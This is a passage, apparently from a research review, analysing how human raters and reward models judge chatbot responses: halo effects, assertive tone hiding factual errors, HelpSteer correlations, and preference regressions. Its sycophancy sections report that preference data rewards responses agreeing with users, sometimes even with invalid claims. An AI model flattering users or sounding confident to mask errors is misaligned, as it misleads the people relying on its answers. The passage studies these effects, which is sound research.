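The penalty makes it very hard for such rare errors to get a nonzero weight. If the error marks are uncorrelated, the formula above reduces the estimated effect of an error that occurs in a share $p$ of responses by $\alpha / (p(1-p))$ points. For an error in 1% of responses, the reduction is about one rating point. For an error in three of 900 responses, it is about three points, so raters could have rated every harmful response two and a half points lower and the weight would still have been zero.

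The same arithmetic strengthens the finding that refusal had the largest effect. About 2% of responses were refusals and about 6% had marked factual errors, so the penalty reduced the effect of refusal by roughly half a point and that of factuality by only a fifth of a point.

The low weight on factuality is harder to interpret because nobody told the quality raters to look anything up. If they take off two points for a factual error when they notice one, but notice only one in four, the regression will give factuality a weight of about half a point. The weight therefore reflects both how much raters mind factual errors and how often they notice them. Separating the two matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what people prefer, but hardly matters to a developer who trains a model on the ratings, because false statements lower the ratings only slightly either way.

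The regression also assumes that the effects of different errors add up, which Hosking and colleagues could hardly have tested with these data. About 17 of the 900 responses were refusals and 54 were marked as having factual errors, so we would expect only one response to have both if the two were unrelated. Hosking and colleagues fitted no interaction terms, and they report the weights without a measure of how well the weighted sum predicts the ratings.

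### Answers to the wrong prompt

Some of the pairs contained a distractor, a response the same model had written for a different prompt. Hosking and colleagues included these mainly to check that annotators were paying attention, and annotators rated the distractor lower over 97% of the time.

The distractors also test for halo effects. An answer to the wrong prompt is irrelevant and misrepresents the request, so annotators should mark it down for relevance and inconsistency. But it is no more likely than the response it is paired with to contain false statements or contradict itself. The instructions told annotators that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality and contradiction, yet they marked distractors as worse on both. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of a response and then judge each error type in light of it.

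This is direct evidence of a halo effect because the experimenters made the response worse in one respect and the ratings of another respect fell. Correlations between ratings, such as those in the HelpSteer dataset, are weaker evidence, since an answer that is good in one way may really be good in others. The statistical corrections for this are fragile. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation that remained between essays' trait scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality. For the same human raters, the correlation was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model used only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it used both human and LLM scores.

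The distractor test showed a halo effect for only some error types. Annotators marked distractors no worse on repetition, refusal or formatting. This may be because a reader can see a repeated list item or a refusal at once, while judging truth takes effort and is more easily influenced by a general impression.

### Assertive and hesitant versions

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the style of the models' responses. They told the models to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", in an authoritative and persuasive way, in simple words suited to a child, or in technical language. Including a baseline without these instructions, the experiment produced 1,500 responses from five models and 7,200 annotations. Separate groups of people rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

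Tone might change how many errors a model actually makes, so the authors themselves checked 300 responses for each error type. They concede that their marks are not completely free of bias. The instruction to sound hesitant raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the results below exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors |
|---|---|---|
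| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the authors in every condition, and the gap was widest for assertive responses. They marked more than half as many as the authors in hesitant responses, about a fifth as many in baseline responses and a tenth as many in assertive ones. They judged hesitant responses three times as likely as assertive ones to contain a factual error, while the authors found half as many errors in hesitant responses as in assertive ones. Inconsistency followed a similar pattern. Crowdworkers marked it in 2.6% of assertive responses, and the authors marked it in 19.3%.

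The authors' percentages correspond to only 6 of 48 hesitant responses and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the difference could be chance. The evidence that the gap between crowdworkers and authors grew is a little stronger, at roughly two standard errors. Besides differing in tone, the hesitant responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. It is hard to tell from these figures how much each attribute affected the quality ratings, partly because the two overlap. People rated simply worded responses as less assertive. The assertiveness question was headed "Persuasiveness" and asked annotators how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. A well-argued answer is persuasive even in a mild tone, so some of the 0.68 probably reflects good content. When Hosking and colleagues instructed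 models to vary their tone, assertive responses got only slightly higher quality ratings than the baseline, although hesitant ones got the lowest of all.

Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 13B was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Meta had trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning on human preferences, which may have increased its assertiveness more than its quality. The researchers call this preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

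Raters who trust an assertive answer could be making a reasonable guess, if models are more assertive when they are right. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), tone is only a weakly valid cue, in the terms of the lens model. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but three quarters of all wrong answers were unhedged. Tone separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

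### When missed errors look like an interaction

Hosking and colleagues' result is about how one attribute affects the measurement of another. This effect is easy to confuse with an interaction in how people value the two attributes, because both can produce the same table of ratings.

Suppose a rater gives every response 4 points, takes off 2 if she notices that it is wrong, and ignores tone. She notices 60% of the errors in hesitant answers and 10% of those in assertive ones. Right answers then average 4 in either tone, while wrong answers average 2.8 if they are hesitant and 3.8 if they are assertive. An analyst who knows which answers are wrong will find a large interaction between correctness and assertiveness, with assertiveness adding a full point to wrong answers and nothing to right ones. The interaction disappears if the analyst uses the errors she noticed in place of the true ones,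 because her scoring rule is additive and has no term for tone.

This apparent interaction also has the opposite sign to the one we might expect if readers resent confidence in a mistaken answer. Readers can only resent it if they know the answer is mistaken. If some raters notice the error and others don't, the resentment of the first group could cancel the misplaced trust of the second, and the ratings would look additive. To find out how people value the combination of correctness and tone, an experiment has to vary the two separately and establish what the raters believe about correctness, most simply by telling them which answers are correct.

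### Experiments that cross correctness with style

Few experiments meet even the first requirement. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three papers on expressed confidence, with an average of 151 participants. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that style changes which errors people notice. There is much less evidence that style changes how people value an answer they know is wrong.

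In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave 800 people one AI explanation each of a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. Some explanations were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The wording was hedged, neutral or confident. People reported an error in 50% of hedged explanations and 41% of confident ones, but tone had no significant effect on their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. These averages are too low to cover only flawed explanations, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms about sound ones. Their models allowed for interactions, and the effect of tone on error reports looked largest for missing steps.

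Their data also show that errors barely lowered trust when people missed them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who spotted the flaw in a flawed explanation rated their trust in the system at 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it and 3.23 for people given sound explanations. Some of the lower trust among those who spotted the flaw may have come first, because people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for a mistake.

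The clearest report of an interaction is in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied answer length. Twenty-four professionals judged whether an LLM had answered each of 15 reasoning questions correctly. They recognised wrong answers 54% of the time when the answers were of medium length, but only 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long. They recognised right answers between 72% and 81% of the time across the three lengths. They accepted short answers about equally often whether the answers were right (72%) or wrong (75%).

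This interaction is in people's ability to detect errors, and Friedman and colleagues didn't ask how much anyone liked the answers. It is also fragile, because they sorted the answers into length groups afterwards and only seven of the 15 were wrong, which leaves an average of two or three wrong answers per group. Anything unusual about those few questions would look like an effect of length.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI responses, but not their correctness, and measured how much 304 people changed their beliefs. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most. This doesn't establish an interaction, because an additive model with a curve for confidence would predict the same best combination if detail always helps and the effect of confidence peaks in the middle. *Optimal presentation of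 decision explanations*, a study of medical diagnosis, tested for an interaction between the format of the AI's explanation and the AI's reliability. It found that each affected trust but found no interaction, though the test statistics imply only 22 participants.

The largest experiment, in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed each of 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. About 4,100 of them also saw a sign of high or low confidence, usually a label or percentage below the answer. Partway through, the researchers told participants whether the answer was right.

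Before learning which answers were right, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at 3.62. High-confidence answers also got 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so confidence affected the ratings as much as correctness did. Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two. But given the spread of the ratings, the interaction contrast has a standard error of about 0.06, so the test could easily miss an interaction of 0.1, two thirds the size of the main effects. The result is therefore only weak support for additivity.

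When Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was correct, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations. Telling people that a chatbot was wrong probably exaggerates their reaction, but a change this large suggests that raters who give factuality little weight often haven't noticed the errors.

The reveal also produced the closest result to a true interaction. In interviews before the experiment, people said that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong one would be a serious failure. One of the eight interviewees said, "I'll be very mad." In the experiment, the changes in trust and in overall impression of the chatbot after the reveal both depended on the combination of confidence and correctness (p = 0.025 and p = 0.012, respectively). Warren and colleagues report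 that trust fell especially far after confident errors.

The interaction is small. It accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in trust changes, compared with 46% for correctness, and amounts to roughly 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale. Trust may have fallen further after a confident error because people resented the confidence, or only because the confidence had made them trust the answer more at first. If they resented it, people who know that an answer is wrong should trust the chatbot less when the answer was confident than when it was hesitant. If they trust it equally, the interaction comes from what they believed before the reveal.

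## The HelpSteer ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity

NVIDIA built its HelpSteer datasets to train reward models. Each annotator rated both a response's overall helpfulness and four separate attributes, whereas Hosking and colleagues had one group of people mark errors and another rate quality. The datasets are far larger than Hosking and colleagues' 900 responses, but halo effects may have influenced every correlation in them.

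### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

For the original dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected 37,120 responses that an NVIDIA model had written to about 10,000 prompts. Around 200 US contractors rated the responses, with one person per response. They used five scales from 0 to 4:

- **Helpfulness:** how useful the response is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether it includes all the relevant facts, without errors.
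- **Coherence:** whether it is clear and consistent.
- **Complexity:** how much expertise someone would need to write it.
- **Verbosity:** how much detail it goes into.

The second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, has fewer responses but more careful ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gathered 21,362 responses, two to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts were questions that ChatGPT users had shared online. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best and dropped the response if their helpfulness ratings still differed by more than that. Altogether, NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations.

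After rating both responses to a prompt, the same annotators chose between them and wrote down their reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published these choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released choices for 40,476 pairs of responses, covering science questions, computer code and conversations in 13 languages other than English.

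NVIDIA excluded unsafe content, so these datasets can't show how much people care about safety.

The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the first two datasets. The last column gives the agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements count more than small ones.

| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
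|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

### What the other attributes add to correctness

Wang and colleagues fitted a linear regression of helpfulness on the other four attributes in HelpSteer. The four together accounted for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and each was a statistically significant predictor.

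However, correctness alone explains nearly all of this variance. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525 before rounding, which squares to 72.7% of the variance. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together therefore add only about 0.3 percentage points. With 37,120 responses, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, but it adds almost nothing to the prediction because it overlaps so much with correctness. The two attributes must correlate at between 0.7 and 0.8 for these figures to be consistent. The overlap may exist because weak responses really are both wrong and confusing, or because annotators gave responses they disliked low scores on everything.

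Wang and colleagues report no interaction terms, so the regression doesn't test whether coherence matters more in a correct answer than in a wrong one. The unexplained 27% of the variance could come partly from interactions and curved effects, as well as from the noise of relying on a single annotator.

### Why the correlations changed

Coherence correlated less strongly with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues attributed this to better models, which wrote coherent responses nearly every time. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. The correlations for complexity and verbosity were also lower, and they concluded that these attributes influenced annotators less than before.

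A correlation depends on how much each attribute varies, so it is a poor guide to how much one point is worth. We can convert the correlations into slopes by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of helpfulness and dividing by that of the attribute:

| Attribute | Helpfulness points per attribute point, HelpSteer | Helpfulness points per attribute point, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.81 | 0.97 |
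| Complexity | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.27 | 0.10 |

A one-point difference in coherence or complexity went with a larger difference in helpfulness in the second dataset than in the first, even though the correlations were lower. Only verbosity had a weaker relationship with helpfulness by both slope and correlation. The slopes do not separate each attribute's effect from the effects of the others. The datasets also have different prompts, and the responses in the second are three times as long.

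Verbosity may have mattered to annotators despite the correlation of 0.06. On NVIDIA's scale, 0 is as short as possible, 2 is average for the prompt and 4 is long-winded. If annotators liked medium-length answers best, a linear correlation would miss most of the effect.

The best length may also depend on the prompt, which would be an interaction between length and prompt. In one of NVIDIA's training examples, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3. A one-word answer to a request for a travel plan would presumably get a much lower rating.

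### Are correctness and helpfulness separate ratings?

A correlation of 0.94 means correctness and helpfulness share 89% of their variance. Someone who knew only a response's correctness score could predict its helpfulness with a typical error of 0.42 points on the five-point scale. If the final scores are whole numbers, at least 80% of responses must have received the same score for both.

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness drives helpfulness, and that factual accuracy became more important once nearly all responses were coherent. Annotators may instead have formed one impression of a response and used it to rate both correctness and helpfulness.

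We can use the agreement figures to test one version of this alternative, in which each annotator has a personal reaction to the response that affects both ratings. When two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.79, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92, so noise makes up about 8% of its variance. If annotators' mistakes on the two questions were unrelated, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness could not exceed 0.92. The actual correlation is 0.94, so annotators who overrated a response's correctness also tended to overrate its helpfulness.

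A halo effect would produce this, but so would annotators missing a factual error and finding the response more helpful as a result. Either way, most of the correlation must come from something annotators share rather than from personal reactions, because averaging leaves so little noise. Even if every mistake affected both ratings equally, the correlation without mistakes would still have to be about 0.94.

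One likely cause is the overlap between the definitions. In HelpSteer2, a response gets full marks for correctness only if it completes the task and includes every necessary detail. It gets full marks for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request. A response that does only half of what the user asked should lose points on both scales, even if every statement in it is true.

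The rise in the correlation from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2 may not mean that accuracy became more important either, because averaging ratings from several annotators could produce the same rise. Suppose that the two questions measure the same thing, that noise makes up 21% of the variance of a single annotator's rating, and that the noise in the two ratings correlates at 0.3. A single annotator's ratings would then correlate at 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.3, or 0.85, and averages of three annotators would correlate at 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.3, or 0.94. This calculation assumes that annotators were equally reliable in both datasets, which we can't check because HelpSteer had only one annotator per response.

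The data are therefore consistent with correctness and helpfulness being nearly the same rating under two names. Correctness may still have a causal effect on helpfulness, but a correlation between two such similar questions is weak evidence of that effect. Experiments that change only the facts in a response would provide much better evidence.

Correctness explains 89% of the variance in helpfulness. Up to 8 percentage points of the remaining 11% could be noise, so other attributes, curved effects and interactions together account for between 3% and 11% of the variance. Even a share this small could include reversals, as it did for Slovic's stockbrokers.

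### How disagreement affects the weights

Annotators agreed much less about coherence than about correctness, partly because nearly all responses were coherent and there were few clear differences to agree on. Coherence ratings averaged over three annotators have a reliability of about 0.69, compared with 0.92 for correctness.

Such a gap can make equally important attributes look unequal. If correctness and coherence each have a true weight of 0.5 and correlate at 0.5, a regression with these reliabilities and independent noise would give correctness a weight of 0.54 and coherence a weight of 0.33. An analyst might conclude that correctness matters 60% more than coherence. With a halo effect, the noise in the ratings would no longer be independent, which could hide or exaggerate this difference.

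NVIDIA's filtering probably also favoured correctness. The last step removed responses on which annotators disagreed about helpfulness, without considering the other scales. This raised agreement on correctness from 0.72 to 0.79, almost as much as agreement on helpfulness. Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only 0.01 each. This step may also have been more likely to remove responses that annotators found helpful for different reasons, which would reveal the most about how people trade off attributes.

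### From ratings to choices

Annotators could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid, but they could not declare a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, and these averages correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

The correlation is high partly because the same people had just rated both responses. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, annotators were to call one response "much better" only if its helpfulness rating was at least 2 points higher.

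Even so, choices contain information that the ratings don't, because two responses may both deserve a 3 even though one is a little better. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. About 27% of pairs in HelpSteer2 were tied on helpfulness, so this happened in roughly one pair in eight.

NVIDIA's guidelines also influenced these choices. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators had to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. The choices therefore show how people apply NVIDIA's priorities, which may differ from their own.

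A weighted sum of scores from 0 to 4 can express a strict order of priorities. If three attributes have weights of 25, 5 and 1, top scores on the two less important attributes add 24 to the total, which is less than the 25 added by a single point on the most important one. So even if an additive model reproduces people's choices, those people may never trade one attribute for another.

### The reasons annotators gave

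Wang and colleagues identified which attributes annotators mentioned by searching the written reasons for related words, such as "accurate" and "missing" for correctness or "concise" and "detailed" for verbosity. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they also asked an LLM whether each reason discussed each attribute.

| Attribute | HelpSteer2-Preference, keywords | HelpSteer2-Preference, LLM | HelpSteer3-Preference, keywords |
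|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 67.7% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |

Both keyword columns come from Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper. The 2024 paper gave much lower figures for the same dataset, including 12.9% for correctness and 4.0% for verbosity. The later count is more plausible, since the reasons averaged about 100 words and the LLM found correctness in 61.4% of them. The percentages for HelpSteer3-Preference are lower at least partly because NVIDIA limited the reasons to one or two sentences.

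Verbosity appears in almost a third of the reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference, yet it had almost no correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. One explanation is that annotators liked detail in some responses and disliked it in others. The keyword list for verbosity includes praise for both short and thorough answers, so the count doesn't show which kind annotators preferred. Some annotators may also have used "detailed" to mean complete, which NVIDIA counts as correctness.

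People can also leave out influences they don't notice or don't want to admit. By the LLM's classification, only 0.3% of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference discussed how assertive or authoritative the responses were. Wang and colleagues think such stylistic reasons are rare because their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. This is possible, but Hosking and colleagues' annotators missed more errors in assertive responses, and annotators can't mention errors they missed.

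### A weighted score that does not measure preferences

NVIDIA's reward model for HelpSteer2 reads a response and predicts all five ratings. To rank responses during training, Wang and colleagues combined three of the predictions into one score:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

The researchers chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a response that should win and one that should lose. This is therefore not a regression of human preferences on attributes, although it looks like one. Some reward models do learn such weights from human choices, but the targets here were the benchmark's answers, which include correct solutions to maths problems, refusals of unsafe requests and some verdicts by GPT-4.

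The formula also adds helpfulness, an overall judgment, to two of its supposed parts. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are so similar that their relative weights hardly affect the score. On HelpSteer2's human ratings, swapping the two weights would produce a score that correlates with the original at more than 0.999.

When the researchers evaluated their 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, they also gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity a weight of −0.4. These two weights probably work together. If complex answers tend to be long, the combination gives higher scores to answers that are sophisticated for their length. Complexity's larger weight than coherence therefore probably doesn't mean that people care more about complexity.

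### Reward models with one rating or five

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings with one trained on all five attributes. Both started from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute model scored 92.4%.

The five-attribute model scored lower even though its weights were chosen to maximize its score on RewardBench itself. The researchers tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all. One combination gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so the weighted sum can't have done worse than the same model's helpfulness prediction alone. The difference must therefore come from how the two models were trained.

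The gap is also small, equivalent to about 18 of the 2,985 tasks if each counted equally. It suggests that the extra ratings didn't help on this benchmark, but it doesn't test additivity, because a neural network that predicts helpfulness directly from the text can learn interactions without any attribute ratings.

Further training the helpfulness model on the human choices raised its score to 93.7%, while further training it on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings left it at 92.9%. The difference is again small, but it fits the finding that people often prefer one of two responses with the same rating.

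In 2025, Wang and colleagues replaced RewardBench with RM-Bench because the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench and some of its answers could be identified by their formatting. RM-Bench compares right and wrong answers in both short and long versions, so we can check whether length and correctness interact in a reward model trained on human choices.

The model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference preferred the correct answer in 84.6% of pairs when both answers were short and 83.3% when both were long. When the correct answer was short and the incorrect one was long, this fell to 59.8%. Length therefore had a large effect, but correctness gave almost the same advantage at either length, as an additive model would predict. These are averages, so opposite interactions between length and correctness on different prompts could have cancelled out.

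The size of the length effect is surprising because NVIDIA had told annotators that verbosity should usually not directly influence their choices. A model trained on the other languages started from the same language model but was much less sensitive to length. Its preference for the right answer fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% when the wrong answer was longer. The English model's strong preference for length therefore probably comes from its training data, perhaps because longer English answers were often more complete.

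## Regressing pairwise choices on dozens of labelled properties

NVIDIA's annotators supplied both the overall judgments and the attribute scores. Other researchers take an existing dataset of choices between two responses and have an LLM label the responses, which limits halo effects and makes it practical to use dozens of properties.

### From labels to weights

The LLM either rates each response on every property or states which of the two has more of it. Either way, the analyst ends up with a number $\phi_j$ for each property $j$. It is +1 if response A has more of the property, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are level. A logistic regression then predicts the choice:

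$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j \phi_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the strength, except that only the direction of each difference counts, so a slightly friendlier answer gets the same +1 as a far friendlier one. The conversion also discards the scores of the individual responses, and an analyst would need those scores to compute product terms for interactions.

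Each weight $\alpha_j$ also has a prior, which is the analyst's assumption about it before seeing the data. The two regressions below use a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. A sampling algorithm draws thousands of plausible sets of weights, and the analyst reports their average or median. If two responses are equal on every other property, the one with more of property $j$ wins with probability $\sigma(\alpha_j)$. A weight of 0 gives 50% and a weight of 0.24 gives 56%.

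The prior pulls weights towards zero, especially for properties that rarely differ within a pair. Suppose an analyst has 360 pairs and a prior with a scale of 0.1, as in the first study below. In 36 pairs, the responses differ on a property unrelated to the others, and the response with more of it wins 27 times. The raw win rate is 75%, but the model's estimate is about 55%.

### Twenty-nine properties in Chatbot Arena

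Two studies from 2023 and 2024 established this method. They analysed responses from models now far out of date, so their regression weights may not apply to current chatbots.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used 5,240 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. They left out ties and conversations with more than one turn. GPT-4-Turbo labelled most of the 29 properties, which fell into three groups:

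- **Basic (21):** for example, whether the response is harmless, clear, friendly, funny, authoritative or lengthy, or admits the model's limits.
- **Query-specific (5):** whether it clarifies an unclear request, shows empathy, satisfies explicit constraints, supports the user's stances or corrects the user's mistakes.
- **Errors (3):** how many minor, moderate and severe errors it contains.

A program counted words for the length property, and two responses were treated as different in length only if the shorter one had less than 70% as many words as the longer one.

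Li and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 11 scenarios, such as code, creative writing and unsafe requests, so the weights can depend on the type of prompt, although the model remains additive within each scenario. For exam questions, users most liked answers that had no severe errors, worked step by step and sounded authoritative, while for advice they most liked answers that were rich in information, long and well formatted. Some of this variation must be noise, because most scenarios had only 400 pairs. That gives a typical win probability a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is enough to reshuffle a ranking of 29 properties.

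They repeated the analysis on the choices of 32 LLMs. The table shows how often a response with fewer errors would win if everything else were equal, averaged over the scenarios.

| Severity of errors | Chatbot Arena users | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

Users also liked responses that supported their stances and disliked responses that admitted limits, particularly after an unsafe request. GPT-4-Turbo gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

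The difference between users and GPT-4-Turbo over errors is probably exaggerated. The votes come from many users with different tastes, and pooling them pulls the weights towards zero, whereas GPT-4-Turbo is a single, fairly consistent judge. GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the errors, so an error it overlooks affects neither its labels nor its choices, while a user who notices that error will vote against a response labelled error-free. But noise in the votes can't easily explain why, in chitchat and questions of value, users favoured length most while GPT-4-Turbo most favoured the absence of severe errors.

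The fitted models predicted 78.1% of users' choices and 86.8% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Li and colleagues don't say that they measured these accuracies on held-out pairs. If they used the fitted pairs, the figures could overstate accuracy on new pairs by several points, because each model fits 29 weights to about 360 pairs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes each property acts independently and may miss complex interactions.

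An experiment by Li and colleagues gave some evidence that the properties causally affect preferences. They instructed four models to write answers with the three properties that a judge favoured most or least, then compared these answers with GPT-4-Turbo's standard ones. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, asking for the properties it favoured most raised GPT-4-Turbo's win rate from 50% to 82%. When two of the researchers judged 80 questions, the most-favoured properties raised win rates by at most 3.75 points, or three answers out of 80, while the least-favoured properties lowered them by between 2.5 and 20 points. This asymmetry is consistent with an additive model if the models' ordinary answers already had most of what people like.

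### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the same kind of regression to test whether human choices reward sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to seek approval in unwanted ways. They drew 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 properties, including truthfulness, empathy, humour and assertiveness.

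No property changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Four properties of that strength, all favouring the same response, would together raise its chances to 72%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped. When Sharma and colleagues left out parts of the data or individual properties, an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor than matching the user's beliefs.

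The result for beliefs combines two labels, one for views the user states and one for views the user implies. Sharma and colleagues reported the labels' joint effect because the two weights were too strongly correlated to separate reliably. Combining them is a sensible way to handle collinearity, but it also makes it easier for beliefs to outrank properties that have only one weight.

Agreement can be good when the user is right, but a single weight on agreement can't show whether people also want it when they are wrong. To examine this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to label how valid each user's claim was and how far each response agreed with it. On 398 examples, the LLM's judgments matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than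 the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |
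| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |

If agreement had the same value whatever the claim, we would expect the numbers in each column to be similar. In HH-RLHF, the advantage of agreeing mostly disappears when a moral or interpersonal claim is invalid. In Community Alignment it turns slightly negative, and in Chatbot Arena it grows. These differences suggest that the value of agreement depends on whether the claim is valid, but in a way that varies with the judges and their instructions.

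The evidence for a reversal is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues required only 100 comparisons per cell, and at that minimum the −2.3 would have a standard error of more than 5 points. They also didn't hold other properties constant, so responses that agreed with invalid claims may have differed in other ways.

People may also reward agreement with a false claim because they don't know it is false. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two responses to a common misconception, one that corrected it and one that convincingly endorsed it. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Part of the weight on agreement may therefore reflect errors that people missed, as with the assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

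### Letting the data suggest the properties

A fixed list can only confirm or reject what the researchers thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead extract the properties from the responses:

1. A language model converts each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
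2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair.
3. An LLM looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the choice.

The regression in the last step includes one feature at a time and controls only for length, so each effect includes the influence of other properties that tend to accompany the feature. The regressions of Li and Sharma try to separate these influences.

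*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim et al., 2024) also takes one property at a time. A property's score is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has more of it, minus the share in which the preferred response has less. For human choices between summaries, matching the source's intent scored 0.596 and matching its formality scored 0.594. The scores may be this similar because the two labels usually favour the same summary, in which case people could care about only one of them.

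Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets and found that people's preferences often conflict. A refusal lowered a response's win rate by 31 points in Chatbot Arena, where the alternative was often unsafe content, but HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. To compare datasets on the same properties, they had an LLM label 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

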